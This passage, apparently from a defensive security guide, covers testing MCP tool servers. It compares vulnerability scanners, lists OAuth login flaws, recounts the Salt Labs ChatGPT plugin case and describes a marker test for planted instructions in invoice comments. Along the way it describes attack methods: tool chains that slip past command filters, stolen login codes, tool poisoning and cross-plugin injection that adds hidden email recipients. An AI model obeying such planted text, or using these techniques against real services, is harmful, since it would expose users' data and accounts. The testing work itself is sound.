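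In the first stage, a language model proposes a handler for each tool. SCAN-MCP accepts the proposal only if the handler is in the file that registers the tool or in a module that file can reach, the surrounding code connects it to the tool, and the code is at the stated location. It then extracts a slice, which contains the handler and any of the developer's own functions it uses, but no code from outside libraries. SCAN-MCP found no acceptable handler for 9,654 tools, about 11% of the total, and the researchers excluded these from the analysis.

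In the second stage, a language model marks where untrusted data enters each slice and where a dangerous operation occurs, and proposes paths between them. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, it also judges whether the first could supply data to the second or create a condition the second needs. Conventional code joins the accepted pairs into chains of up to four tools. It keeps a chain only if it starts with untrusted input, passes data between tools at least once, and ends in an operation that affects the server or the network.

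One such chain involves two tools on the same server, `execute_command` and `write_file`. `execute_command` blocks dangerous commands such as `rm`, which deletes files, but it checks only the command it receives, not the contents of any script that command runs. An attacker can therefore use `write_file` to save a script containing `rm`, then run the script with `execute_command`.

In the third stage, the language model writes a test for each candidate, with the calls to make, the inputs and the expected effect. Analysts then run selected tests by hand in an isolated virtual machine. The paper separates three levels of assurance:

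- A *candidate* is a path or chain that passed the automatic checks in the second stage.
- A *reported finding* also has a proposed test and a predicted effect, but nobody has necessarily run the test.
- A *confirmed finding* is one where an analyst ran the test and saw the predicted effect.

SCAN-MCP reported 27,123 findings across the whole collection, including 8,422 chains. To measure its accuracy, the researchers randomly sampled 100 servers, balanced by source and programming language. The model proposed 470 tests on these servers, which automatic filters reduced to 150 reported findings. Analysts confirmed 124 of the 150 (83%), including 105 of the 130 single-tool findings and 19 of the 20 chains. They couldn't test some of the other 26 because a login or storage service was unavailable, so a few may also be real.

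The researchers also ran the last tool in each of the 19 confirmed chains by itself, from the same starting state. The effect never appeared, which is good evidence that these flaws depend on the earlier steps.

The 83% from the sample can't reliably be used to estimate how many of the 27,123 findings in the full collection are real flaws. The sampled servers had 1.5 reported findings each, against 2.7 in the full collection. Servers with at least 50 tools produced about 31% of all chain findings but none of those in the sample, so the 83% is weak evidence about large servers. Zha and colleagues treat the total as a sign of risk, not a count of flaws.

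They ran four other scanners on the same 100 servers and applied the same test for confirmation:

| Scanner | Reported | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| mcp-scanner, from Cisco | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A language model reading the code without SCAN-MCP's other steps | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |

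A high share of SCAN-MCP's findings are confirmed, but it misses some real flaws. AI-Infra-Guard found 43 confirmed single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP did not. When the researchers switched off SCAN-MCP's filters, reported findings rose from 150 to 519, and confirmed findings from 124 to 168. The filters had therefore removed 44 real flaws along with 325 reports that nobody could confirm. This is probably a sensible trade for a survey of 10,000 servers. A developer with one plugin might do better without the filters, since 519 findings on 100 servers is only about five per server.

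SCAN-MCP also has limitations that no setting can fix. It examines one server at a time, so it cannot find a chain that runs through two plugins. It can miss handlers that a program creates at runtime, and it cannot analyze precompiled code.

### Four other systems

VIPER-MCP, the scanner by Sun and colleagues, tests servers through a language model. It uses CodeQL to trace arguments to dangerous operations. It then writes requests in ordinary language, gives them to an agent connected to the server, and records whether a hostile value reaches the operation. If it doesn't, VIPER-MCP rewrites the request and tries again. In a scan of 39,884 repositories, it found 106 previously unknown flaws and observed the effect of each. Of these, 67 have received CVE numbers.

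An October 2026 press report, *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026), gave a different count, 253 verified flaws in 118 MCP servers. The figures come from the paper *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026). The system that found the flaws, also called ToFu, is a fuzzer, a program that sends many varied inputs to other software and watches for failures. ToFu uses each tool's description to work out which inputs the tool should reject.

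mcp-sec-audit, the over-privilege audit by Huang and colleagues, looks for powerful capabilities, such as running commands or writing files. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) compares the ten official software libraries for building MCP servers and clients with the 275 clauses, or individual rules, in the June 2025 version of the MCP specification.

| System | What it takes in | What it reports | Measured accuracy | Blind spots |
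| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VIPER-MCP | Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code, and a server it can run | Requests that trigger command injection, SSRF or path traversal | No false alarms on 130 servers that experts judged safe; missed 10 of 130 vulnerable ones | Other types of flaw, such as SQL injection and login errors |
| ToFu | Tool descriptions, and a Python or JavaScript server it can run | Calls that break a rule implied by the description | Of 508 candidates, 103 were not flaws and 152 were duplicates | Tools that need an account or outside service; flaws that need several calls |
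| mcp-sec-audit | Python code and tool descriptions, or a server running in a sandbox | Capabilities, with a risk score | Flagged 2 of 9 deliberately vulnerable servers from their code, and all 9 by running them | JavaScript code; whether a capability is actually a flaw |
| Clause analysis by Yang and colleagues | Source code of the official MCP libraries | Clauses that a library does not implement | About 86% of sampled gaps were real; it found about 87% of the real gaps in the sample | Flaws in a plugin's own code |

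VIPER-MCP's figures look the best, but its own earlier scan had already found 67 of the 130 vulnerable test servers. If it detected all 67 again, its ten misses were all among the other 63. That is a miss rate of 16% on those servers, compared with the published 7.7% overall.

Ananto and colleagues also ran VIPER-MCP on their own 273 servers, where it confirmed 11 exploits. Four were in tools meant to run code or commands that the caller supplies. In one case, the agent read the machine's password file through `applescript_execute`, a tool for running scripts. Sun and colleagues exclude such tools from their definition of a flaw, so these four findings are false alarms by that definition, whereas VIPER-MCP had none on Sun and colleagues' test servers. VIPER-MCP also failed to confirm an SSRF flaw that ToFu reported in the directus-mcp server, because its agent tried only a harmless public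 address.

That failure shows a more general problem with testing through a model. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds to trigger a command injection because the agent kept cleaning up the hostile argument. Results also depend heavily on which model writes the attacks. VIPER-MCP succeeded on up to 88 of the 130 vulnerable servers with GPT-5.4-mini, but on at most 2 with Claude Haiku 4.5, because Haiku refused to write the attacks. A scan that finds nothing may therefore mean only that the model refused.

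ToFu avoids this by sending hostile values straight to the tool. A language model selects checks from a fixed set and suggests starting inputs, but ordinary code evaluates the result, for example by comparing the files a tool opened with the folder it is allowed to use. The researchers then reproduced each candidate finding and read the server's code to see what the tool was meant to do.

The 253 flaws are less alarming than their number might suggest, because the harm from 173 of them depends on which program or person reads the output. In 115 of these, a tool returns hostile text without making it safe to display. The other 58 are log injections, which let an attacker add false lines to a log. ToFu also found 64 path traversals, 7 SSRF flaws and 3 command injections.

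The results of a fuzzer like ToFu vary between runs. Three identical runs produced 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three. A candidate that disappears from the next scan may still be there, so the developer should save the call that triggered it and replay it after a repair. The fuzzer also needs to run in a sandbox, because during the study one server deleted files outside its workspace and another started processes without limit on the test machine.

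The over-privilege audit is useful for checking whether a plugin can do more than its job requires. If mcp-sec-audit reports that the invoice plugin can run commands, the developer can ask why, and remove the capability or restrict the server's environment. There is little evidence that the audit detects flaws well. All nine servers in its main test were deliberately vulnerable, so a program that flagged everything would also have scored nine out of nine. Huang and colleagues give no false-positive rate. Five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7, although their planted flaws ranged from hostile instructions to outdated packages. The score may depend less on the flaws than on what the servers have in common when they run.

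Yang and colleagues found 1,270 gaps between the libraries and the specification. One concerns the rule that a server should notify the client when its list of tools changes. The Python library had a function to send this notice, but adding a tool did not call it. A developer who relies on the library could easily assume that the notice goes out, so it is worth changing a tool on the staging server to check that it does.

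A second step was meant to separate exploitable gaps from harmless ones, but it ruled out only 5 of the 1,270. At the error rates the researchers measured, over 150 of the gaps don't exist, so the second step must have classified most of these as exploitable too. The researchers sent 26 reports to the libraries' maintainers, who acknowledged 20. But the 23 reports they filed publicly didn't include a method of attack, so an acknowledgement of one of these is evidence that the gap exists, not that it can be exploited.

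### Why most alarms can be false

Estimates of how many MCP servers have flaws differ widely. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) ran mainly ordinary code scanners on 222 Python servers and found at least one weakness in 191 (86%). ToFu found reproducible flaws in 118 of 273 servers (43%). VIPER-MCP found 106 flaws, fewer than three per thousand repositories. The three studies chose their servers differently and counted different things. MCP-in-SoS counted suspicious patterns in code, ToFu counted reproduced rule violations, and VIPER-MCP counted new flaws of three types that a model could be led to exploit.

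How often a scanner's alarms are right depends partly on the share of tools that are flawed. If 5% of 1,000 tools are flawed, a scanner that catches 90% of the flawed tools and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 32% of its alarms will be right.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed tools | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Sound tools | 95 | 855 | 950 |
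| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The scanner raises 140 alarms, of which 45 (32%) are real. It classifies 90% of tools correctly, but there are 19 sound tools for every flawed one, so most of its alarms are false. If half the tools were flawed, 90% of the same scanner's alarms would be real.

A test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe servers can make a scanner's alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. In Sun and colleagues' test, Cisco's scanner flagged 35 of the 130 vulnerable servers and 32 of the 130 safe ones. About half its alarms were correct, but only because half the servers were vulnerable. If 5% were vulnerable, about 5% of its alarms would be correct, which is little better than picking servers at random. However, the scanner mostly checks descriptions, while the flaws in this test were in the code.

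The security company Trend Micro ran into the same problem. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, had an AI agent look for flaws in about 19,000 repositories, and it flagged 17,558. A second pass with the same model removed fewer than 15% of them. The researchers then gave a random sample of 2,287 to a different model, which kept 438. They reviewed these by hand and confirmed 93, or 21% of the 438 and 4% of the sample. More than half of the 438 were wrong or irrelevant in context. In some, the model reported that an attacker could write to a database when the server openly allowed this.

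Oliveira and Fiser then multiply the number of repositories by 4% to estimate that they contain about 770 exploitable flaws. But the 4% is a share of alarms, so it should be applied to the roughly 15,000 alarms left after the second pass, which gives about 610. Both figures exclude any real flaws among the 1,849 alarms the second model rejected, and nobody checked whether there were any.

Scanner alarms are more reliable for some kinds of flaw than for others. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared a scanner's output with 414 manual labels, all by one person, and found that 56% of its alarms were correct. The share was 79% to 93% for flaws that a simple pattern can identify, such as a package listed without a fixed version. It was only 17% to 24% for flaws that depend on what the program later does with a value, such as passing text to a shell. Most of the dangerous flaws in a tool's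 code are of this second kind.

Agreement among scanners that an agent skill is clean is weak evidence, so adding a second scanner is of limited help. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners of these skills, which plugin packages can include. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 listings. Among the audited cases that no scanner had flagged, about 24% deserved a flag, after weighting.

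### Reproducing a candidate

Testers should therefore reproduce a candidate finding before reporting it to anyone else. In the worked example, someone who reported every alarm would send 95 false reports. Yang and colleagues estimate that a report takes about 30 minutes to prepare and that maintainers typically need about two days to respond, so most of the burden falls on the maintainers.

Suppose a scanner flags `fetch_attachment` for SSRF. The tester can check it as follows:

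1. Confirm that the server lists the tool and that the flagged code is its handler. One of the false reports from Cisco's scanner concerned code that no tool exposed.
2. Write down the rule that the behaviour would break, here that the tool may download only from approved hosts. `applescript_execute` would fail at this step, because running scripts is its job.
3. Reset the staging server and run the earlier SSRF tests on it, with the allowed host as a control.
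4. Save the exact calls, the version of the code and the logs, so that someone else can repeat the test.

To check a finding that involves a chain of tool calls, the tester runs the last tool alone as a control, starting from the same clean state, as in Zha and colleagues' study. If the effect still occurs, the flaw is in the last tool and the developer should fix it there.

If the direct call confirms the flaw, the tester can try to trigger it through a model. This shows whether an outsider could exploit it with a planted comment or link, which affects how urgent the repair is.

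Sometimes a test can't run, perhaps because the tool needs an account the tester doesn't have. The tester should then record what was missing and leave the candidate open, rather than count it as a false alarm or report it as a flaw.

Developers have more freedom with their own code. If a scanner flags a command run through a shell, and the safer version takes ten minutes to write, it makes sense to switch without first proving that an attacker could exploit the original.

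## Testing login, permissions and separation between users

Scanners such as VIPER-MCP and ToFu largely stop at the login, so the invoice plugin's developer has to test this part separately. The tester needs two invented customers, a browser, and a program that can intercept and change web requests. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Burp Suite, a common program of this kind, to test the logins of 119 live MCP servers. Its counts give some idea of which checks developers miss most often.

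### From the login page to the tool call

The bakery's owner sees a login page and an approval button. Behind them, the platform exchanges several messages with the plugin's MCP server and its login service, which OAuth calls the authorization server. The login service may be the developer's own code or another company's product. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, sets out this order:

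1. The platform calls the MCP server without a token. The server answers with HTTP status 401, which means that the caller must log in, and points to a file that identifies the login service.
2. The platform identifies itself to the login service with a client ID.
3. The platform opens the login page in the owner's browser.
4. The owner logs in and approves the scopes. The login service sends the browser back to the platform with a short-lived code.
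5. The platform exchanges the code for an access token.
6. The platform attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks it before running a tool.

The link in step 3 contains most of the values that a tester will want to change:

```
https://login.example.com/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://platform.example/client.json
  &redirect_uri=https://platform.example/callback
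  &scope=invoices:read
  &state=Vq81xT0c
  &code_challenge=uF3k9...
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &resource=https://mcp.example.com
```

The code goes to the address in `redirect_uri`. The platform generates a random `state` value and checks that the browser returns with the same value, to make sure that the login began in the same browser. `resource` identifies the MCP server that the token is for, which OAuth calls the token's audience.

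The code challenge is part of a proof key, or PKCE. For each login the platform makes up a secret, the verifier, and sends only a hash of it:

challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

The platform sends the verifier in step 5, and the login service repeats the calculation. Someone who steals the code as it passes through the browser cannot work out the verifier from the challenge, so they cannot use the code.

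A second login of the same form connects the invoice plugin to the owner's account at the accounting service. Zhou and colleagues found such a login on 81 of their 119 servers. In this login, the plugin takes the platform's place, so it must create and check the state value itself, and it receives a separate token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the plugin from forwarding the platform's token to the accounting service or accepting tokens meant for other services.

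The tester starts with an ordinary login and an ordinary call, to confirm that both work, and then changes one thing at a time:

| Check | Who must make it | Test | Result that reveals the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact redirect address | Login service | Change the host in `redirect_uri`, then only the path | The code arrives at the changed address |
| State value | Platform in the first login, plugin in the second | Connect A's accounting account, stop before the final redirect, and open that link in B's browser | B's plugin account now shows A's books |
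| Proof key | Login service | Leave out the challenge, change the method to `plain`, or send a wrong verifier | The login still produces a token |
| Single use of the code | Login service | Exchange the same code twice | A second token |
| Audience | MCP server | Send a token that the same login service issued for a different test server | Anything but a 401 |
| Expiry | MCP server | Send a token one minute after it expires | Anything but a 401 |
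| Scope on every call | MCP server | With a token for `invoices:read`, call `search_invoices` and then `send_invoice` | An email goes out instead of a 403, the status for missing permission |

A plugin can work perfectly for its users and still fail several of these tests. A platform that follows the specification always sends a proof key, so ordinary use doesn't show whether the login service would accept a login without one. On 81 of the 119 servers, the login service accepted a login with no proof key or with the weaker `plain` method. Twenty-eight servers, including some of those 81, accepted a changed redirect address. Fifteen of the 28 allowed a completely different domain, and the other 13 allowed smaller changes, such as a path that did not exist.

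State values in the second login need careful checking because some developers store the address for the final redirect there, where anyone can decode and edit it. Zhou and colleagues found 40 servers that did this, and seven of them followed an address the researchers had altered. Developers can avoid this by using a random string as the state value and keeping the address on the server.

The scope test makes two calls because a server may check only the first and rely on that result for the second. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research finding that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored login for later calls, whoever makes them. To test for this, the tester sends the same request in quick succession with A's token, then B's token, then no token.

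The most common flaw was in step 2. All 119 servers let new clients register automatically, and 114 accepted any redirect address from an anonymous registrant. An attacker can therefore register a client and send the bakery's owner a link to the plugin's real login page. If the owner approves, the code goes to the attacker. The proof key does not prevent this, because the attacker started the login and has the verifier. The owner's main protection is an approval page that shows where the code will go, but 72 of the servers did not show the destination.

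Zhou and colleagues report that every server they tested had at least one flaw. They tested only servers with automatic registration, so this result is a poor guide to servers that register clients by hand. The other counts are more useful to a developer because the researchers confirmed each flaw manually.

Automatic registration can also let a new client bypass the approval page. Suppose the plugin uses one fixed client ID at the accounting service, which stores the owner's approval of the plugin in a browser cookie. When a new client starts a login in that browser, the accounting service finds the cookie and skips its approval page. The Model Context Protocol's security guide therefore requires the plugin itself to ask the owner to approve each new client. To test this, the tester can connect customer A once, register a second test client, and open that client's login link in A's browser.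 If the second client receives a code before A has approved that client, the plugin has the flaw.

### Why a valid token is not enough

A server that passes all these tests has established that a token is genuine and current, and that it permits the tool. It has not established that invoice 2002 belongs to the caller. The scope `invoices:read` permits reading invoices in general, and the model writes the invoice number into the arguments. The server has to connect the two:

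```js
// Unsafe: any customer can read any invoice
db.query('SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = $1', [number])

// Safe: the company comes from the verified token
db.query('SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = $1 AND company = $2',
         [number, token.company])
```

The unsafe version would pass the earlier SQL injection test because it sends the invoice number to the database separately from the query. It fails only when one customer requests another customer's invoice.

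For this test, the developer creates companies A and B on the staging server. A owns invoice 1001 and B owns invoice 2002, each with an attachment that contains a different invented phrase. The tester then calls every tool for both companies' records:

| Caller | Record owner | `search_invoices` | `fetch_attachment` | `send_invoice` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | Invoice 1001 | Text of A's attachment | One email |
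| A | B | No match | Refusal | Refusal, no email |
| B | B | Invoice 2002 | Text of B's attachment | One email |
| B | A | No match | Refusal | Refusal, no email |
| A, with a read-only token | A | Invoice 1001 | Text of A's attachment | 403, no email |
| A, with a read-only token | B | No match | Refusal | 403, no email |
| Nobody (no token) | A or B | 401 | 401 | 401, no email |

The cells where the call should succeed are the controls. The tester needs to try both A's access to B's data and B's access to A's, because a server set to use A's account for every call would pass half the table by accident. As in the earlier tests of the server's code, these calls should go directly to the server, not through the model.

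A refusal can also reveal too much. If the server answers "not your invoice" for 2002 but "no such invoice" for 9999, any customer can find out which invoice numbers exist. The server should give the same answer to both requests.

Two more tests catch errors that single calls miss. In the first, A searches for all invoices from March, and B immediately runs the same search. If the server caches results by the search arguments alone, B receives A's invoices. In the second, the developer removes A's access at the accounting service and repeats A's calls to see how long the plugin keeps returning data from its own copy.

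The damage a missing check can do depends on the plugin's credentials. The accounting service will return any customer's invoice if the plugin uses one master key, as in the confused deputy example. A separate token for each customer lets the accounting service reject the request too, provided that the plugin selects the token from the verified login and not from an argument. When a request is rejected, a tester should check the accounting service's log to see whether the plugin or the accounting service rejected it. If the accounting service did, the plugin's own check is missing and its cached copy is unprotected.

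### Salt Labs and the original ChatGPT plugins

An error of this kind gave outsiders a way to reach private code through ChatGPT's first plugins. Salt Labs, Salt Security's research team, found it and two other login flaws in 2023. *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024) describes all three.

The first flaw was in PluginLab, a framework that other companies used to build their plugins. One of these plugins, AskTheCode, answered questions about a user's GitHub repositories. During installation, the user's browser sent PluginLab a member ID and received a login code for that member. PluginLab did not check that the request came from that member. An attacker could install AskTheCode in their own ChatGPT account, replace their member ID with a victim's, and read the victim's private repositories without the victim clicking on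 anything. The ID was a hash of the victim's email address, which anyone could calculate, and another PluginLab endpoint returned it on request.

This flaw affected dozens of plugins, and PluginLab had to repair it. Although AskTheCode's developer could not have done so, they could have found the flaw with two accounts, by logging in to one and sending the other's ID.

The second flaw was in the plugins themselves. The login page of Charts by Kesem AI accepted any redirect address, so an attacker could send a victim a link that delivered the victim's code to the attacker's site. Carmel found the same flaw in several other plugins. Some plugins checked the domain but ignored the path. Every plugin's return address was on ChatGPT's domain, with the plugin's ID in the path, so an attacker could change the path and receive the code through their own plugin. Each developer had to fix their own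 login page.

The third flaw was in ChatGPT. An attacker could start installing a malicious plugin, stop at the last step and send the final link to a victim. If the victim clicked the link, ChatGPT installed the plugin in the victim's account without confirmation and connected it to the attacker's login. The plugin could then receive what the victim wrote. ChatGPT used a state value, but an attacker could guess it. Only OpenAI could fix this, and TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins* confirms that it did.

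Salt Labs reported the ChatGPT flaw to OpenAI on 10 July 2023 and the others to PluginLab and Kesem AI that September. It published the flaws on 13 March 2024, after all three companies had fixed them. Salt Security (2024) said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws, and PluginLab's internal investigation found no compromised user data.

Carmel partly blamed OpenAI's documentation, which explained how to build the login but did not stress the redirect check. The MCP specification now requires login services to match the redirect address exactly, but 28 of the 119 servers in Zhou and colleagues' study still accepted a changed address, so better documentation has not been enough.

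### How many servers lack a login they need

Studies of plugin authentication tend to produce alarming totals that need breaking down. An early example, *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Ren and colleagues, 2024), found broken access control in 173 of 1,038 ChatGPT plugins. It also found 368 that could leak developers' credentials or related details, such as the location of an interface. *Security study based on the Chatgpt plugin system* (Ren, 2024), a thesis from the same project, gives details of what appears to be the same 173. It reports that 141 answered requests without requiring any token, 24 required a token but accepted an invalid one, and eight answered outside requests that carried a valid token.

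The 24 are clearly flaws. Whether the 141 are depends on what the plugins returned, because a plugin that only gives the weather forecast has little reason to make people log in. (A second table in the thesis divides the other 32 plugins differently, but it also gives 141 for those without a token.)

The same question applies to Nicolás Padilla's *Exposed by Design*, the study of public MCP servers whose SSRF tests were mentioned earlier. Padilla collected possible addresses from eleven sources, including certificate records, package registries, plugin directories and internet-wide scans. A program then sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection and counted the server as confirmed if it gave a valid reply. Four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers. Padilla tested 414 of them with Corvus, a program with 34 test modules, and filed reports on 68 vulnerabilities.

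Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. Some of these used fixed tokens or API keys instead, but the study's discussion treats all 380 as unauthenticated. A better figure comes from the third run, in which 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential.

Padilla's method also left out many servers with a working login. A server that follows the specification returns a 401 error when a first request has no token, and the study did not test servers that returned authentication errors. The 91.8% therefore describes only servers that accepted the opening message without authentication. Zhou and colleagues, who also counted protected servers, found that 41% of 7,973 live servers had no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30% used OAuth.

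Padilla also counted 687 tool instances, across the 640 servers, that offered to run shell commands without a login. The study identified them largely by names and descriptions such as `run_command`. It reports 17 to 41 servers with such tools per run, so many of the 687 are probably on the same servers. Some of the tools may run inside a sandbox, where a command can do little harm.

The sample is small and unstable. Censys, a company that scans the internet, had listed over 21,000 MCP endpoints in May. Of the 464 servers in the third run, 193 had disappeared three days later. The study covers only servers on the public internet, and one person checked the findings.

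None of these studies measured how many open servers needed a login. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers they found and saw mostly tests and demonstrations, but they don't give the sample size. One server was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone read over 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

In Padilla's third run, 41 of the 106 servers that required no credential had open shell tools. If the tool names are a fair guide to what the tools do, at least roughly 39% of these servers should have required a login. Including servers that exposed private data without a shell would raise that share. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because a demonstration server can hold no private data and still let strangers run commands on its host.

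Developers can go through their own plugins' tool lists to see which tools need a login. A tool needs one if it returns anything that isn't public, changes data, sends messages or runs commands. All three tools in the invoice plugin do at least one of these.

### The specification of July 2026

Authorization is still optional in the MCP revision of 28 July 2026, as it was in the June 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists several smaller changes to the login and one large change to the protocol around it.

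The main change to the login protects platforms that use many login services. A dishonest service might trick the platform into sending it a code issued by an honest one. Login services should now include their own identity in the link that returns the code. If the identity is included, the platform must check that it matches the service where the login began before exchanging the code. Including the identity is only recommended for now, but a later version will probably require it, so developers may as well add it. Platforms must also keep the credentials they get from each login service separate.

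The revision also deprecates automatic registration, the mechanism behind the most common flaw in Zhou and colleagues' study. Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the preferred client ID is a web address, as in the link above. The login service downloads a file from that address, which lists the client's name and permitted redirect addresses, so an attacker can no longer use a platform's client ID with their own redirect address. But anyone with a website can publish such a file under a plausible name, so the approval page still has to show where the code will go.

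With this replacement, the login service opens an address that a stranger supplies, so the SSRF tests for `fetch_attachment` apply to it too.

The big change is that sessions have been removed. Previously, a server could give each connection a session ID and store a record of what had happened under it. Now each request is independent, so a server that needs to keep data between requests, such as a half-finished batch of invoices, issues a handle, which the model sends back as an ordinary argument.

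Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that this shifts enforcement from the protocol to developers. Kale warns that "a handle planted or read via prompt injection is a valid credential". The specification's security guide forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication, so the warning misdescribes the rules, but it is a reasonable prediction about careless servers. The guide recommends but does not require that servers tie each handle to the user in the verified token. Handles also pass through the model's context, where hostile text can reach them.

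Kale is less convincing on how much of this is new. Session IDs had a similar weakness, and the security guide for earlier versions covers their theft. Kale's table of changes also includes the rule that a server must reject tokens issued for another server, but *Key Changes* does not list that rule, and Zhou and colleagues date it to June 2025. Developers were already responsible for checking each token's audience, expiry and scope. Their new work is mainly protecting handles, along with the download in the new registration method.

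One more row in the two-account matrix can cover handles. A starts a batch of invoices and receives a handle, then B sends that handle with B's own token, which the server should refuse. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes support for the revision as still rolling out on the day of its release, so a plugin that also serves older clients needs the same test for session IDs.

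However, tying handles to users does not prevent A's own model from misusing A's handle. If a comment on an invoice causes the model to send the batch to the wrong address, the server receives A's handle with A's token, and every check in this section passes.

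## Testing for hostile instructions in tool text and data

Testing the server alone cannot reveal this kind of misuse, because the misuse starts in the text that the model reads. The developer has to test the plugin and the model together and measure how often the misuse occurs over many attempts.

### Three ways a plugin can mislead the model

A plugin can mislead the model through its tool descriptions. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) explains that the model treats a description as trusted context. A malicious developer can therefore use one to steer the model's behaviour, which security researchers call tool poisoning. An honest developer's descriptions are more likely to be careless than hostile. In 2023, for example, AMZPRO's instructed the model to reply in English. Descriptions that a program assembles from data need particular attention. If `search_invoices` listed some of the user's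 customers in its description as examples, a customer could choose a name that reads as an instruction.

The developer writes all of this text and can fix any of it. To test it, the developer saves a reviewed copy of the tool list, fetches the list from the live server with several test accounts, and compares each result with the saved copy. Someone then reads each description and removes any instruction to the model that isn't about using that tool.

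Outside content that a tool returns, such as the café's comment, is harder to deal with because the developer doesn't control its wording or the model that reads it. An honest developer can test thoroughly for hostile instructions in this content but can fix only part of the problem.

A plugin can also affect other plugins in the same conversation. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes how text from one server can stay in the model's context and change how the model uses another server's tools. In one example, a hostile server's text makes the model add a BCC recipient when it calls another server's email tool.

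The invoice plugin could carry such an attack or be its target. If it passes on a hostile comment that affects another plugin, the fix is the same as for any outside content. If another plugin's text affects `send_invoice`, the developer can only restrict what `send_invoice` accepts.

Only the platform operator can separate plugins from each other, and doing so makes them less useful. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) points out that the MCP specification defines no isolation between servers, because its designers wanted tools to work together. In the paper's tests, when the user had to authorise each flow of data between servers, attacks scored 31.7% and usefulness scored 87.4%. Banning all such flows reduced these scores to 8.7% and 61.8%.

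### The marker test on an invoice

A marker is a harmless instruction that leaves a trace in a log if the model follows it. The tester plants markers in staging data, gives the model ordinary tasks, and watches for tool calls that those tasks don't need.

For the invoice plugin, the tester creates an unpaid invoice for the Harbour Café in a test company's account. The invoice's comment contains a normal remark about a delivery, then a request to email the invoice with `send_invoice` to `marker-017@example.com`. The developer owns that address, and the staging server stores outgoing emails instead of sending them. Each trial uses a new number in the address, so the tester can match any stored email to the conversation that produced it. The request should contain no disguise or pressure, because plain wording can show that a comment can trigger a call and is of little use to anyone who copies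 the test files.

The tester then opens a new conversation and asks for a summary of the café's unpaid invoices. This task requires no email, so any call to `send_invoice` counts as forbidden. Three controls make the result easier to interpret:

- The tester asks the model to send the invoice to the café and checks that the email appears in the staging log. If `send_invoice` is broken, a clean result means nothing.
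- The tester checks the server's log to confirm that the reply from `search_invoices` included the comment. Otherwise the model never saw the marker.
- The tester runs the same task on a copy of the invoice without the marker, to find out how often the model calls `send_invoice` for other reasons.

For each trial, the tester records every stage that the forbidden call reached:

| Stage | What happened | Where the tester can see it |
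| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed | The model wrote a call to `send_invoice` | The approval request, or a notice that the platform blocked the call |
| Blocked | The platform or the server refused the call | A platform block appears only on the platform's side; a server refusal appears in the server's log |
| Confirmed | The person running the test approved the call | The test record |
| Carried out | The server accepted the call and produced the email | The staging mail log |

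The server's log doesn't show calls that the platform blocks. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *ChatGPT App MCP tool calls blocked by OpenAI safety checks*, a developer reports that ChatGPT blocked a harmless flight search before it reached the server. In a marker test, an empty server log could therefore mean either that the model ignored the comment or that it obeyed and the platform blocked the call.

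Suppose that in 300 trials the model proposes the forbidden call nine times. The platform blocks four of these calls and asks for approval of the other five. The tester approves all five, and the server refuses them because the marker address is not on file with the accounting service. A report that said only that no email went out would be accurate, but it would hide that the model followed the comment in 3% of trials. If a later release broke the server's address check, the same five approved calls would send emails.

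OpenAI's API makes proposed calls easier to count. According to OpenAI's guide to MCP servers, a call that needs approval appears in the output as an `mcp_approval_request`, and a call the platform has sent to the server appears as an `mcp_call`. Both include the arguments. A test program can require approval for every call, save each request, and refuse the forbidden ones, so the developer can run hundreds of trials against a specific model without supervising them.

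ChatGPT has its own permission settings and safety checks, so the tester should repeat some of the trials there. A private test may still not match what the public gets. *Approved ChatGPT app's tool calls getting blocked*, a developer's post, reports blocked calls only after the app was published, and none in Developer Mode or in the company's own workspace.

The test is harder to score when the task itself requires an email. If the user asks the model to resend the invoice to the café and the marker specifies a different recipient, the model should call `send_invoice` but may use the wrong address. The tester then has to define the forbidden call by its arguments, in this case as a call with any recipient except the café's address.

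Read-only tools need the same scrutiny because they can leak data without changing anything. OpenAI's guide describes a web page containing instructions for the model to look up a customer and put the customer's email address into a link. Opening the link discloses the address to whoever runs the site. In the invoice plugin, `fetch_attachment` could leak an invoice total the same way, so the tester should plant a marker that requests a link containing an invented total, then search the logs for that number. The list of approved hosts from the SSRF tests should prevent the leak, provided outsiders can't read an approved host's logs.

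Finally, the tester repeats the trials with the marker in other places that outsiders can write to, such as the customer's name, the description of an item on the invoice, and the text of an attachment.

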